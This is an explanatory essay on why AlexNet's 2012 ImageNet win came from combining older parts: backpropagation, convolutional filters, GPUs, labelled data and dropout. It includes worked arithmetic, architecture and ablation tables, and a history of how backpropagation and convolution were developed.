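# The 2012 deep learning breakthrough as a combination of older parts

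## What happened in 2012 and why the age of the parts matters

In October 2012 an artificial neural network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), a yearly contest in naming the objects in photographs. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best team (ImageNet, 2012). Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built the network, now called AlexNet after Krizhevsky. Its win set off the research and spending that led to present-day AI.

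AlexNet's main parts were older than its 2012 result. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams had described the training procedure in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), and by the mid-1990s banks were using the same type of network to read cheques. The chips came from video gaming. A Princeton team collected the photographs with little thought of neural networks, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

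The age of the parts makes the date of the breakthrough hard to explain. If researchers could have combined them years earlier, the delay came from what they believed and what they chose to work on. If some part was too weak until about 2012, that part caused the delay, and anyone who measured its growth might have had some warning. The two explanations also suggest different things about the next jump in AI. Choosing between them takes some knowledge of how the parts work.

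### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. For a photograph, the input list holds the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel, and the output list holds a score for each possible category. The network computes the output through many small calculations called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by separate numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. AlexNet's neurons used the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

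Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs. A "deep" network has several layers. Without the bend in each neuron's response, the extra layers would add nothing, because a layer that multiplies by 0.5 followed by a layer that multiplies by 3 does exactly what one layer that multiplies by 1.5 would do.

Training sets a network's weights automatically. It starts from random weights, runs an example through the network and compares the output with the right answer. The loss is a single number that measures how far apart the two are, and training aims to reduce it. The usual method is gradient descent, which calculates how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight grew slightly, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This is repeated with other examples many thousands of times. *Deep learning* (LeCun, Bengio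 and Hinton, 2015) compares the loss to a hilly landscape in which the weights give the position and each step goes downhill.

The slopes are hard to find because a weight in an early layer affects the loss only through the layers after it. AlexNet had 60 million weights, so nudging each one in turn and rerunning the network to measure the change in the loss would take 60 million runs for a single downhill step. Backpropagation finds every slope with one run forwards and one run backwards.

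### Backpropagation with two weights

Take the smallest network that shows the idea: one input, two weights in a row, one output. The input x is 2, the first weight w₁ is 0.5, the second weight w₂ is 3, and the right answer is 5. (With ReLU neurons the numbers would come out the same, because every value along the way is positive.)

The forward pass first computes the middle value, h = w₁ × x = 0.5 × 2 = 1, and then the output, y = w₂ × h = 3 × 1 = 3. If the right answer is 5 and the loss is the squared difference, the loss is (3 − 5)² = 4.

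The backward pass starts at the loss and works towards the input, using the chain rule from school calculus at each point. If changing one quantity changes a second, which in turn changes a third, the chain rule multiplies the two effects to get the overall effect.

| Slope of the loss with respect to | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the output, y | 2 × (3 − 5) | −4 |
| the second weight, w₂ | −4 × h = −4 × 1 | −4 |
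| the middle value, h | −4 × w₂ = −4 × 3 | −12 |
| the first weight, w₁ | −12 × x = −12 × 2 | −24 |

Both weights have negative slopes, so raising either one lowers the loss. At this point, raising w₁ lowers it six times as fast as raising the other. A small change confirms the slope for w₁: when w₁ goes from 0.5 to 0.501, the loss falls from 4 to about 3.976, which is 24 times the change in w₁.

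One step of gradient descent moves each weight by 0.01 times its slope. The first weight becomes 0.74 and the second 3.04, the output rises from 3 to about 4.5, and the loss drops from 4 to about 0.25. With a step ten times as large, the weights would become 2.9 and 3.4, the output would overshoot to 19.72, and the loss would rise to about 217. Much of the skill in training networks is in avoiding this kind of overshoot.

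The saving comes from reusing slopes that have already been calculated. The −4 at the output was used for both w₂ and h, and the −12 at h would be used for every weight feeding into h. Johnson (2022), in lecture slides on the same kind of toy example, splits each step into an "upstream" slope that arrives from later in the network and a "local" slope that depends only on the current calculation. Slides from Stanford's CS231n course stress the practical benefit that a programmer can assemble any network from standard pieces without deriving its slopes afresh.

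The same arithmetic can leave the early layers of a deep network hardly learning, because the slope for an early weight is a product with a factor or two from every later layer. Older networks often used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose slope is never more than 0.25. Ten sigmoid layers multiply the signal by at most 0.25^10, or about one millionth, unless large weights make up for it. ReLU has a slope of exactly 1 wherever its input is positive, so it does not shrink the signal in this way.

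Multilayer networks were attractive from the start because of what training does to their middle layers. The 1986 paper reported that the units between input and output "come to represent important features of the task domain" without anyone specifying those features. By contrast, the runner-up in 2012, a team from the University of Tokyo, applied existing hand-designed recipes for measuring edges, textures and colours to every photograph and trained only a simple classifier on the results.

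### Filters that slide across an image

Connecting every neuron to every pixel is wasteful. A colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels holds 120,000 numbers, so a neuron connected to all of them needs 120,000 weights. Training those weights to detect an ear in the top left corner doesn't help them detect one in the bottom right.

A convolutional network replaces such neurons with filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, say five pixels by five, that the network slides across the image one pixel at a time. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and records the sum of the products. For example, if a row of pixels has brightness values 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9 and the filter is the pair −1, +1, the results are 0, 0, 9, 0, 0. The result is zero where the brightness is constant and large at the edge between dark and light. If the edge moves, the 9 moves with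 it, without any change to the weights.

The five-by-five filter needs 75 weights for three colours, while the fully connected neuron needs 120,000. Each layer has many filters, and each filter produces its own map of results. The next layer's filters slide over those maps, so later layers can respond to combinations of edges, then to textures and pieces of objects. Backpropagation sets the filters' weights in the usual way. Because the network uses the same weights at every position, the slope for each weight is the sum of the slopes from all positions, so a single photograph provides evidence from thousands of places.

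A filter with few weights still requires a lot of arithmetic. On the 200-by-200 image, the filter has 38,416 positions and needs 75 multiplications at each, so applying one filter in one layer to one photograph takes about 2.9 million multiplications.

### The chip and the photographs

An ordinary processor (CPU) has a few fast cores that work through instructions largely in order. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has hundreds of simpler calculating units on one chip, because drawing a video game means working out the colour of many points on the screen at once. Applying the filter at 38,416 positions is a similar job. No position depends on the result of any other, so the chip can handle hundreds of them together. The layers still have to run one after another, since each depends on the output of the one before, but almost all the arithmetic is within layers. From 2006 Nvidia offered programmers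 a way to run their own calculations on its GPUs, and the Toronto team trained its network on two of them in about a week.

Backpropagation, as described above, begins with a loss, and the loss requires a right answer. For photographs, a person has to supply that answer, called a label. A labelled dataset is a collection of examples with their labels attached, and ImageNet is a very large one. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. ImageNet's makers took the categories from WordNet, a database that sorts English words by meaning.

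They found candidate images by entering each category's names into several search engines, in English, Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to say whether each picture showed the object named. Several people voted on each image, with more votes for categories that were harder to agree on, such as "Burmese cat" compared with "cat". When Russakovsky and her co-authors later checked 1,500 of the contest's test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

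### How the contest worked

The contest used part of this collection. For 2012 the organisers gave every team the same 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 categories, with 732 to 1,300 images per category. No category contained another, so "dog" did not appear alongside "whippet", but 120 of the categories were dog breeds, which most people find hard to tell apart. Teams also had 50,000 labelled images for checking their progress. The test used another 100,000 images whose labels the organisers kept secret. Teams ran their programs on these and submitted their answers by the deadline, which was 30 September according to the rules from ImageNet (2012).

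The organisers scored programs by top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the correct label was not among the five categories the program listed. Labelling everything in more than a million pictures would have cost too much, so each had only one label. A picture labelled "strawberry" might also show an apple, and a program allowed only one guess would be marked wrong for answering "apple". Allowing five guesses removed most of this unfairness.

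The error is (1/N) × Σ eᵢ, where N is the number of test images and eᵢ is 0 if the label of image i is among the five guesses and 1 if it is not. AlexNet's 15.3% therefore means that it missed about 15,300 of 100,000 photographs, while the Tokyo team's program missed about 26,200. Five random guesses would miss 99.5% of them, and a trained person misses about 5%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). That textbook gives AlexNet's error as 16.4%, which is also an official result. The Toronto team got 15.3% with a version that had learned from additional ImageNet pictures and 16.4% with one that used only the supplied pictures, so 16.4% is the fairer number to compare with the other teams' results.

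Russakovsky and colleagues report that allowing five guesses did not distort the ranking. The entries came in the same order under a stricter measure that allowed one guess, and under another that gave a smaller penalty for confusing two similar categories.

### Parts, and what it means to join them

A part is a method, dataset or device that already works on its own and that someone uses inside a larger system. Recombination means making a new technology by joining existing parts in a new way. Most inventions are recombinations, so saying that AlexNet was one is not very informative without two further ideas.

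A video call is a recombination of older parts, because cameras, screens and internet connections were all useful before anyone combined them for calls. Suppose a call with a poor camera and a slow connection scores 2 out of 10. A better camera alone raises the score to 3, because the connection cannot carry the sharper picture. A faster connection alone also raises it to 3, because the picture is smoother but still poor. Both together raise it to 9. The camera and connection are complementary parts because their joint effect, 7 points, is larger than the sum of their separate effects, 2 points.

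The limiting part of a system is the one whose absence or weakness holds the whole system back at a given time. In a video call with a good camera and a slow connection, the connection is the limiting part, so buying a better camera won't help. After the connection is upgraded, the limiting part may be the camera or the lamp in the room.

Under these definitions, complementary parts have no fixed share of the credit. If someone buys the camera first and the connection second, the camera seems to add 1 point and the connection 6. If they buy the connection first, it seems to add 1 point and the camera 6. The part that arrives last looks decisive, although the earlier one was just as necessary. This problem often arises in histories of AlexNet because several parts arrived within a few years of one another.

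### Three views and four questions

Three accounts of what had been missing compete, and each has serious people behind it.

One view is that backpropagation, convolutional networks and programmable GPUs already existed, and that 2012 added only a team that believed in combining them and had the skill and patience to make the combination work. The dates support this view, at least for the ideas, but a part can exist for decades without being good enough, and so still be the one that limits the whole system.

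Another view is that earlier researchers lacked computing power and data. Understanding AI compares AlexNet with a network that Yann LeCun described in 1998. AlexNet had a thousand times as many weights as the earlier network's 60,000, but the two designs were otherwise much alike. No chip of the early 1990s could have trained AlexNet, and nobody then had the labelled images to train it on. Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, has said that neural networks, big data and GPU computing "converged for the first time" in AlexNet. A third group of researchers thinks it is a serious mistake to leave improvements in training off that list.

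On their view, even with enough chips and photographs, the network would still have failed to train or would have memorised its examples. The Toronto team's summary of its entry gives this view some support. In it, the team credits the speed of training to the type of neuron as well as to the GPU code. It also describes dropout, which switches off a random share of neurons at each training step to prevent memorising, as "a recently-developed regularization method that proved to be very effective". If AlexNet could not have won without dropout, then at least one of its important parts was recent.

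These views overlap more than their defenders tend to admit. If the parts were complementary, all of them were necessary, and the disagreement is about which one limited progress in a given year. Data may have been the limit until ImageNet came out in 2009, and something else for the next three years.

Four questions help to distinguish these views. The most direct is whether anyone could have combined the parts earlier. A convincing case that a team could have done so in 2005 would favour the view that nothing was missing, while a convincing case that it was impossible before ImageNet and fast GPUs would count heavily against it.

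It also matters whether the jump was as sudden as the contest made it look. A list of winners shows only the best method each year. Neural networks could have been improving steadily for a decade as computing power grew, without appearing on the list until they overtook everything else. If they had not been improving beforehand, the jump would point towards a missing method rather than a lack of computing power.

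AlexNet is also a single case, so any pattern drawn from it may be a coincidence. The obvious second case is the transformer, the 2017 network design that underlies current language models. Its central mechanism is attention, in which each item in a sequence, such as a word in a sentence, takes a weighted average of information from the others. A fair test of any general lesson from 2012 is whether the transformer also combined older parts, and whether the same kind of part had been holding back progress.

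AlexNet would have been hard to predict even though its parts were already known. Ten parts allow 1,013 different combinations of two or more, most of them useless. A forecaster in 2009 would have had to pick the right combination and also say when its limiting part would become strong enough.

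## How AlexNet joined the parts

AlexNet passed a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels through eight layers of weights. The first five were convolutional. The last three were fully connected, so each of their neurons had a separate weight for every output of the previous layer. The eighth layer had 1,000 neurons, one per category, and a formula called softmax turned their outputs into probabilities that added up to 1. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the 2012 paper on the winning network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, gives the total as 650,000 neurons and 60 million weights. It also gives the size of every filter, which is enough to count the weights layer by layer.

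| Layer | Make-up | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 96 filters of 11 × 11 × 3 | 34,848 |
| 2, convolutional | 256 filters of 5 × 5 × 48 | 307,200 |
| 3, convolutional | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 256 | 884,736 |
| 4, convolutional | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 663,552 |
| 5, convolutional | 256 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 442,368 |
| 6, fully connected | 4,096 neurons with 9,216 inputs each | 37,748,736 |
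| 7, fully connected | 4,096 neurons with 4,096 inputs each | 16,777,216 |
| 8, fully connected | 1,000 neurons with 4,096 inputs each | 4,096,000 |

Layers 1, 2 and 5 each fed a pooling step, which shrank the maps by replacing each three-by-three block of values with its largest value. Pooling left layer 6 with only 9,216 inputs, from 256 maps of 6 by 6 values.

The five convolutional layers hold 2.3 million weights, under 4% of the total, while layer 6 holds 62%. *Stanza* (2018), a paper on dividing training among several machines, gives almost the same split, with 4.04% in the convolutional layers and 95.96% in the rest.

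### Few weights, many multiplications

Convolution gave AlexNet's first layer far fewer weights than a fully connected layer would have needed. The layer takes in 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers and outputs 253,440. Each filter covers 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights, and the layer's 96 filters have 34,848 in total. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for each pair of input and output, so it would need 150,528 × 253,440 weights, or about 38 billion. At four bytes each, they would take up about 153 GB, and the graphics cards the team used had 3 GB each.

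(The 253,440 is probably a slip. It equals 96 × 2,640, and 2,640 is not a square number, though a filter sliding over a square image should produce a square map. A 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* gives 290,400, which is 96 × 55 × 55. With that figure the fully connected version would need 43.7 billion weights.)

Convolution saves much less arithmetic than memory. The number of weights falls about a millionfold, but the number of multiplications per output falls only about 400-fold, from 150,528 to 363. The first layer still needs 92 million multiplications per photograph. Krizhevsky (2014), in *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks*, estimated that in networks of this type the convolutional layers do 90 to 95% of the arithmetic with about 5% of the weights. Convolutional networks therefore suit GPUs well, since GPUs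 have many calculating units but little memory, although neither was designed for the other.

### Two cards

The team trained the network on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards. In a talk at the contest workshop, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) said that training used about 2 GB on each card, so the whole network would not have fitted on one. A small dataset would have given them little reason to want a network that large, but Krizhevsky and colleagues found that 1.2 million images were enough to train networks too big for a single card.

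AlexNet put half the filters of each layer on each of two graphics cards, which exchanged results only at certain points. Filters in layer 3 and neurons in the fully connected layers received input from both cards. Filters in layers 2, 4 and 5 received only the maps on their own card, so a layer 2 filter is 48 maps deep although layer 1 produces 96. This reduced traffic between the cards and halved the number of weights in those three layers.

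The split affected what the network learned. In the first layer, the filters on one card became mostly colour-agnostic, while those on the other became mostly colour-specific. This happened in every run, regardless of the random starting weights.

The 2012 network was split across two cards to get around a memory limit, but by 2014 the split was unnecessary. Krizhevsky retrained a close variant as a single column on one newer card in 98 hours. Its best guess was wrong for 42.3% of the validation images (the top-1 error), compared with 40.7% for the 2012 network. But the 2012 network averaged its predictions over ten patches of each image, while the 2014 test used only the central patch. Averaging had reduced the error by about 1.5 points on an earlier year's images, so the two networks were about equally good.

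### More weights than the photographs could settle

A network with enough weights can memorise its training pictures and then do badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. Krizhevsky and colleagues roughly estimated this risk by comparing the information in the labels with the number of weights. Choosing one of 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels supply about 12 million bits, or a fifth of a bit for each of the network's 60 million weights. They said in the talk that the network "overfits a lot".

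Their first remedy was data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the pictures. They stored each photograph at 256 by 256 pixels, cut out a random patch of 224 by 224 every time the photograph came up, and sometimes used its mirror image. This multiplied the training set by 2,048 (32 × 32 positions in two orientations), although the copies are very similar. Without it, they wrote, overfitting would have forced them to use much smaller networks. They also shifted the colours of each picture at random, along the directions in which colours vary most across ImageNet, because a change in lighting doesn't change what an object is.

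Augmentation added almost no training time because it ran on the CPU, which was otherwise mostly idle. While the GPUs trained on one batch of pictures, the computer copied the next batch to their memory, altered a third and read a fourth from disk.

The other remedy was dropout, which the larger network had made necessary. At each training step the team switched off a random half of the neurons in layers 6 and 7, which hold almost 90% of the weights. Dropout roughly doubled the number of steps the network needed, which made training speed more important. The team could manage the extra steps partly because ReLU neurons learn quickly and the GPU code was fast.

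### The training run

Training took about 90 passes through the 1.2 million images and lasted five to six days. The network processed pictures in batches of 128, so there were about 840,000 updates of the weights, each taking a little over half a second. The update rule is the gradient descent described earlier with two additions:

v ← 0.9v − 0.0005εw − εg

w ← w + v

Here w is a weight, g is the slope of the loss for that weight averaged over the batch, and ε is the step size. The 0.9v term, called momentum, carries over most of the previous step. The middle term, weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero. Weight decay is usually used only to reduce overfitting, but Krizhevsky and colleagues found that it also helped the network fit its training pictures. They started with a step size of 0.01 and lowered it by hand three times, dividing it by ten whenever the error on the validation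 images stopped falling.

*CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), by a curator at the Computer History Museum, describes how AlexNet was built. Krizhevsky had already written GPU code for convolutional networks and used it on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten categories. Sutskever persuaded him to try ImageNet. Krizhevsky extended the code to two cards, ran it on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house, and spent about a year changing the settings and retraining.

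In a year, one machine could complete about sixty full training runs of six days each. On CIFAR-10, a small network with ReLU neurons learned six times as fast as one with tanh neurons, an older S-shaped type. If that ratio had held for AlexNet, a run with tanh would have taken about a month, and a year would have allowed ten or twelve runs. The authors warn that the size of the effect varies with the network's design, so this is only a rough estimate. It suggests that fast training helped both in the final run and in the search for settings that worked.

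### What the authors called new

Krizhevsky and colleagues made fairly modest claims to originality. They listed as contributions one of the largest convolutional networks trained up to then, the best results on the contest data, fast GPU code that they released publicly, and "a number of new and unusual features" in the design. They described four of these features in order of importance: ReLU neurons, training on two GPUs, local response normalisation and overlapping pooling.

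Local response normalisation reduces a neuron's output when neighbouring filters respond strongly at the same place. The output a becomes a / (2 + 0.0001 × S)^0.75, where S is the sum of the squared outputs of five adjacent filters, including the neuron's own. In overlapping pooling, the blocks of three by three values start two steps apart, so neighbouring blocks overlap by one row or column.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton named a predecessor for three of the four features. They took ReLU from earlier work by Vinod Nair and Hinton, called the two-card layout "somewhat similar" to an earlier network from Dan Cireşan's group, and said that their normalisation resembled one by Kevin Jarrett and colleagues. They described training on altered copies of pictures as the most common way to reduce overfitting. Dropout came from a paper the three had written with two colleagues a few months before.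 Most of what was new was the scale of the network and the work of making the parts run together.

### One network, five networks, seven networks

The winning 15.3% was the score of seven networks whose predictions the team averaged.

| Entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| One network | 18.2% |
| Five networks, averaged | 16.4% |
| One network with a sixth convolutional layer, pre-trained on all of ImageNet | 16.6% |
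| The five networks and two pre-trained ones, averaged | 15.3% |
| Runner-up (University of Tokyo) | 26.2% |

The pre-trained networks first learned to sort all 15 million labeled ImageNet pictures into 22,000 categories, then trained further on the contest's 1,000. The scores for single networks come from the 50,000 validation images, and the authors found that validation and test scores never differed by more than 0.1 percentage points.

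Toronto's lead over Tokyo was 10.9 points. A single network accounts for 8.0 of them, averaging five networks adds 1.8, and the pre-trained pair adds 1.1. So about three quarters of the lead came from one network trained for less than a week on the same pictures every team had. The Tokyo team also combined several classifiers, so averaging was not unique to Toronto.

### How the runner-up worked

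*Scalable Multiclass Object Categorization with Fisher Based Features* (Gunji, Higuchi and colleagues, 2012), the Tokyo team's contest slides, describes their method. The team measured small patches of each picture, six pixels apart and in five sizes, in four hand-designed ways. One, SIFT, records the directions of edges; the others respond to texture, colour or overall layout. The team then reduced each measurement to 64 numbers.

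The next step combined thousands of patches into one description of the picture, called a Fisher vector. The team modelled the patches of typical pictures as a mixture of 256 bell-shaped clusters. For a new picture, the Fisher vector records how its patches would shift the centre and spread of each cluster, which takes 2 × 64 × 256 = 32,768 numbers. The team did this for eight regions (the whole picture, its quarters and three strips), giving 262,144 numbers for each recipe. Learning from labels began only after this step. For each recipe, a linear classifier scored every category with a weighted sum of those numbers, and a further step learned how much weight to give each recipe.

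Each of Tokyo's four linear classifiers had 262,144 inputs and 1,000 categories, which makes 262 million weights. Together they had about a billion, roughly 17 times as many as one AlexNet. According to the slides, the measuring alone took 800 days of processor time, spread over 124 cores, and the whole process took about two weeks. The number of weights therefore doesn't explain why Toronto won. AlexNet learned the filters themselves from the labelled pictures, in several layers, while Tokyo's recipes stayed fixed.

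Fixed recipes for image features may also have been close to their limit. According to ImageNet, the Oxford team and the joint Xerox and INRIA team, which also used Fisher vectors, had error rates of 27.0% and 27.1%, within one percentage point of Tokyo's.

### What each feature added

Krizhevsky and colleagues tested several of AlexNet's features by comparing networks with and without each one. They made most of these comparisons on the 2010 contest images, whose test labels were public.

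| Feature | Comparison | Fall in top-1 error (points) | Fall in top-5 error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU neurons | tanh neurons in a four-layer network on CIFAR-10 | not given; 25% training error six times faster | not given |
| Two cards | one card, half as many filters in most convolutional layers | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Response normalisation | none | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Overlapping pooling | blocks that do not overlap | 0.4 | 0.3 |
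| Colour augmentation | none | over 1 | not given |
| Averaging ten patches of each test picture | one prediction per picture | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Full depth | one middle convolutional layer removed | about 2 | not given |

The two-card row understates the value of a larger network. The one-card network kept its last convolutional layer and its fully connected layers at full size, so it had about as many weights as the two-card network. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton acknowledged that the comparison favoured the one-card network.

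The table has no row for several important features. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported only that the network overfitted substantially without dropout or without the random patches. They called weight decay important but gave no figure. They measured how much ReLU speeds up learning on a small problem, but not how much worse AlexNet would have scored with tanh after the same number of days. They also didn't say how long training would have taken on an ordinary processor.

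The features in the table helped, but none of them decided the contest. The largest measured effect on top-5 error was 1.3 points, and a single network beat Tokyo by 8.0 points, so the team could have dropped any one of the measured features and still won easily. Most of the margin must have come from what every ImageNet run in the table shared: filters learned in several layers, GPU training, 1.2 million labelled pictures, ReLU and the measures against overfitting.

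Each row compares the finished network with the same network minus one part. Adding up the rows would not give each part its share of the credit, because complementary parts have no fixed shares. Showing that two parts are complementary takes four runs: one with neither part, one with each part alone, and one with both. The 2012 paper does not report all four runs for any pair of parts.

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, tested dropout on a forerunner of AlexNet with five convolutional layers. Top-1 error on the 2010 ImageNet images fell from 48.6% to 42.4% when they added dropout and two large fully connected layers together. According to the paper's appendix, the large layers made results worse without dropout but much better with it. The paper also reports that dropout does much less for convolutional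 layers, which have few weights to begin with. Dropout would therefore probably have helped little without the large layers.

That is good evidence that the parts complement each other, with some reservations. The paper gives no figure for the large layers without dropout, and its main text seems to describe the 48.6% network as having those layers after all. The researchers also chose the design that did best with dropout, which biases the comparison towards that design.

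Hsu writes of neural networks, large datasets and GPUs that "each of these needed the other". The mechanics above make that plausible, but the 2012 paper reports no run that tests it by removing the GPU or cutting the data. Without the GPU, the same network could eventually have learned as much, but the team could not have trained one as large in a week. A fair test would therefore compare AlexNet with the best network that an ordinary processor could have trained in the same time, but the team did not train one. Testing the need for data would have been easier, since the team could have trained on a tenth of the pictures.

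A single network pre-trained on all 15 million ImageNet pictures had an error rate of 16.6%, compared with 18.2% for one trained only on the contest's 1.2 million. Some of that 1.6-point improvement may be due to a sixth convolutional layer, which only the pre-trained network had.

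## The view that all the parts were already there

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton credited earlier researchers for most of the parts of their network, and many people have concluded that 2012 added no new idea. The Edge essay *The Neural Net Reloaded* calls theoretical progress since the 1980s "mostly incremental". It says the turning point was brought about "not by fundamentally new insights, but by processing speeds" that allowed larger networks and bigger datasets.

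That passage claims both that the ideas were old and that slow chips were the real obstacle, and the first claim could be true even if the second is false. Historians can check the first by tracing where each part came from, what its makers wanted it for, and how much it had to change before it would work with the others.

### Backpropagation began with rounding errors

A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so a long calculation picks up a small error at nearly every step. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a master's student in Helsinki, wanted to know how far those errors could distort the final result. According to Griewank's *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (2012), the idea for the reverse mode came to him in a Copenhagen park.

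The two-weight network from earlier shows the problem. An input of 2 passes through weights of 0.5 and 3, so the middle value is 1 and the output is 3. If the computer rounds the middle value to 1.001, the output becomes 3.003, and the error has tripled on the way. The factor of 3 is the slope of the output with respect to the middle value. Linnainmaa needed such a slope for every step, because the total error is approximately

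Σ ūᵢ × δᵢ

where δᵢ is the rounding error at step i, and ūᵢ is the slope of the final result with respect to the value that step i produced. He found the slopes by starting at the end, where the slope of the result with respect to itself is 1, and working backwards with the rule

ūⱼ = Σ ūᵢ × dᵢⱼ

The sum covers the later steps i that use value j directly, and dᵢⱼ is the effect of a small change in value j on step i alone. Starting the same rule from the loss gives the −4, −12 and −24 of the earlier example. Training a network uses the same slopes as Linnainmaa's problem, but to adjust the weights.

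Other people with similar needs also used the method. Griewank reports that Gerardi Ostrowski used it about five years before Linnainmaa to model chemical processes, and that Hachtel and colleagues used it in the 1960s to improve electronic circuits. Bernt Speelpenning arrived at it in 1980 while working on compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a machine. Griewank reinvented it in 1987, after a colleague challenged him to find a function whose slopes took much more computation than the function itself.

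Schmidhuber's *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) traces backpropagation further back, to a method that Henry Kelley published in 1960 for control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as rockets. The control methods of the 1960s passed slopes only from one stage to the stage before it, while Linnainmaa's version also handled values that skip stages. Schmidhuber leads a research group with its own claims to credit for deep learning, and he acknowledges that this looks like a conflict of interest, but his dates for backpropagation agree with Griewank's where the two overlap.

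The method kept reappearing because it takes little computation. Griewank quotes the mathematician Phil Wolfe, who wrote in 1982 that people commonly expected computing a function of n inputs and all its slopes to take n + 1 times as much work as computing the function alone. Wolfe said the usual ratio is about 1.5 if the computation is done with care.

Backpropagation saves arithmetic but needs more memory, because the backward pass uses values from the forward pass. In the two-weight example, the slope for w₂ was −4 × h, so the computer had to keep h. With 650,000 neurons and 128 pictures in a batch, AlexNet's forward pass produced about 83 million such values. At four bytes each, they took up a third of a gigabyte, and each graphics card had 3 GB. Griewank writes that memory was originally a big concern for users of the method, and the Toronto team had the same concern with its graphics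 cards.

### Why neural networks got it late

Early artificial neurons output 1 if their weighted sum passed a threshold and 0 if it did not. A small change in a weight usually does not change such an output, so the slope is zero. Because the chain rule multiplies slopes, a single zero leaves every earlier layer with no training signal.

Liu's *backstory of backpropagation* traces the consequences through published interviews with the people involved. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff trained a single neuron by gradient descent in the early 1960s, then spent years trying to train two layers without gradient descent. Widrow recalled that "we would have given our eye teeth to come up with something like backprop". The obstacle was their neurons' threshold, and replacing it with a smooth response would have solved the problem. Liu found neurons with continuous outputs in a 1962 book by Frank Rosenblatt,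 the best-known neural network researcher of the time. Schmidhuber dates gradient descent to 1847 and the chain rule to 1676.

The parts of a trainable multilayer network were in print by 1962. Schmidhuber reports only one early combination of them. In the late 1960s, Shun-ichi Amari and a student used gradient descent to train a network with two adjustable layers. Rumelhart later said that Amari had not done anything with it.

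Paul Werbos worked out backpropagation for networks in about 1971, as a doctoral student at Harvard. His committee first doubted that it would work and later told him it was too simple for a Harvard thesis. Marvin Minsky, a leading figure in AI, refused to support it. Werbos recalled Minsky's explanation that biologists held that neurons send only ones and zeros, and that nobody would believe two outsiders who said otherwise. Werbos got his doctorate in 1974 by applying the method to a political scientist's model of nationalism that the standard procedure was too slow to fit. In 1982 he published a proposal to train neural networks with backpropagation.

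That same year Rumelhart derived backpropagation a different way, by extending Widrow and Hoff's rule for one neuron to several layers. He told Hinton, who argued that it wouldn't work because it would get stuck in poor solutions. Hinton preferred his own rival method, the Boltzmann machine, but changed his mind after spending more than a year trying to improve it. None of his students would program backpropagation, so he wrote the code himself over a weekend.

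The abstract of *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986) introduces "a new learning procedure", and the paper's four references include neither Linnainmaa nor Werbos. Hinton has since told Martin Ford, in the interview book *Architects of Intelligence*, that "lots of different people invented different versions of backpropagation before David Rumelhart." Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) reports a later statement in which Hinton says that he and his co-authors did not know the history when they published the 1986 paper. He claims credit for showing clearly that the method could learn interesting internal representations, which he thinks made it popular. *Automatic Differentiation* (2015), a survey of the technique, likewise describes backpropagation as invented independently at various times and popularized by the 1986 work.

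So many independent discoveries suggest that anyone with a suitable problem could have found the idea, which supports the view that ideas were not scarce. But they also show that a part can exist without helping the people who need it. Linnainmaa wrote his thesis in Finnish and did not present his method as an efficient way to compute slopes. Liu credits Linnainmaa with "priority but no paternity", since neural network researchers did not learn the method from him. Werbos gave his thesis to a pattern recognition researcher, Laveen Kanal, in 1975. Its title mentioned the behavioural sciences but not neural networks, and Kanal later admitted that it had disappeared under other papers on his desk.

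Neither difficulty applied in 2012. Backpropagation had been a familiar method for 25 years by then, and Hinton had helped to make it so.

In a 1991 interview, Minsky gave another reason for the slow start, saying that backpropagation typically needed 100,000 repetitions and that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for it. Schmidhuber estimates that by 1985 computing had become about a thousand times cheaper than in 1970. The question of whether people lacked belief or computing power therefore applies to 1986 as well as 2012, and the interviews contain evidence for both explanations.

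### Convolution from speech to cheques

Kunihiko Fukushima built the first network with the basic convolutional layout, the neocognitron, in 1979. It alternated layers of sliding filters with layers that shrank the resulting maps, and AlexNet's early layers followed the same pattern. Studies of the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, had inspired this line of work since about 1960, according to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014). Fukushima did not train the neocognitron with backpropagation.

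Alex Waibel combined sliding filters with backpropagation in 1987, for speech. His filters slid along a recording, as an image network's filters slide across a picture. From 1989, LeCun's group at Bell Labs developed the combination for images. At one point its system read more than 10% of all the cheques deposited in the United States, according to a book by Cade Metz that Understanding AI quotes. LeCun had published his own form of backpropagation in 1985, in a paper that the 1986 article cites, and had later spent a year in Toronto as one of Hinton's first postdoctoral researchers.

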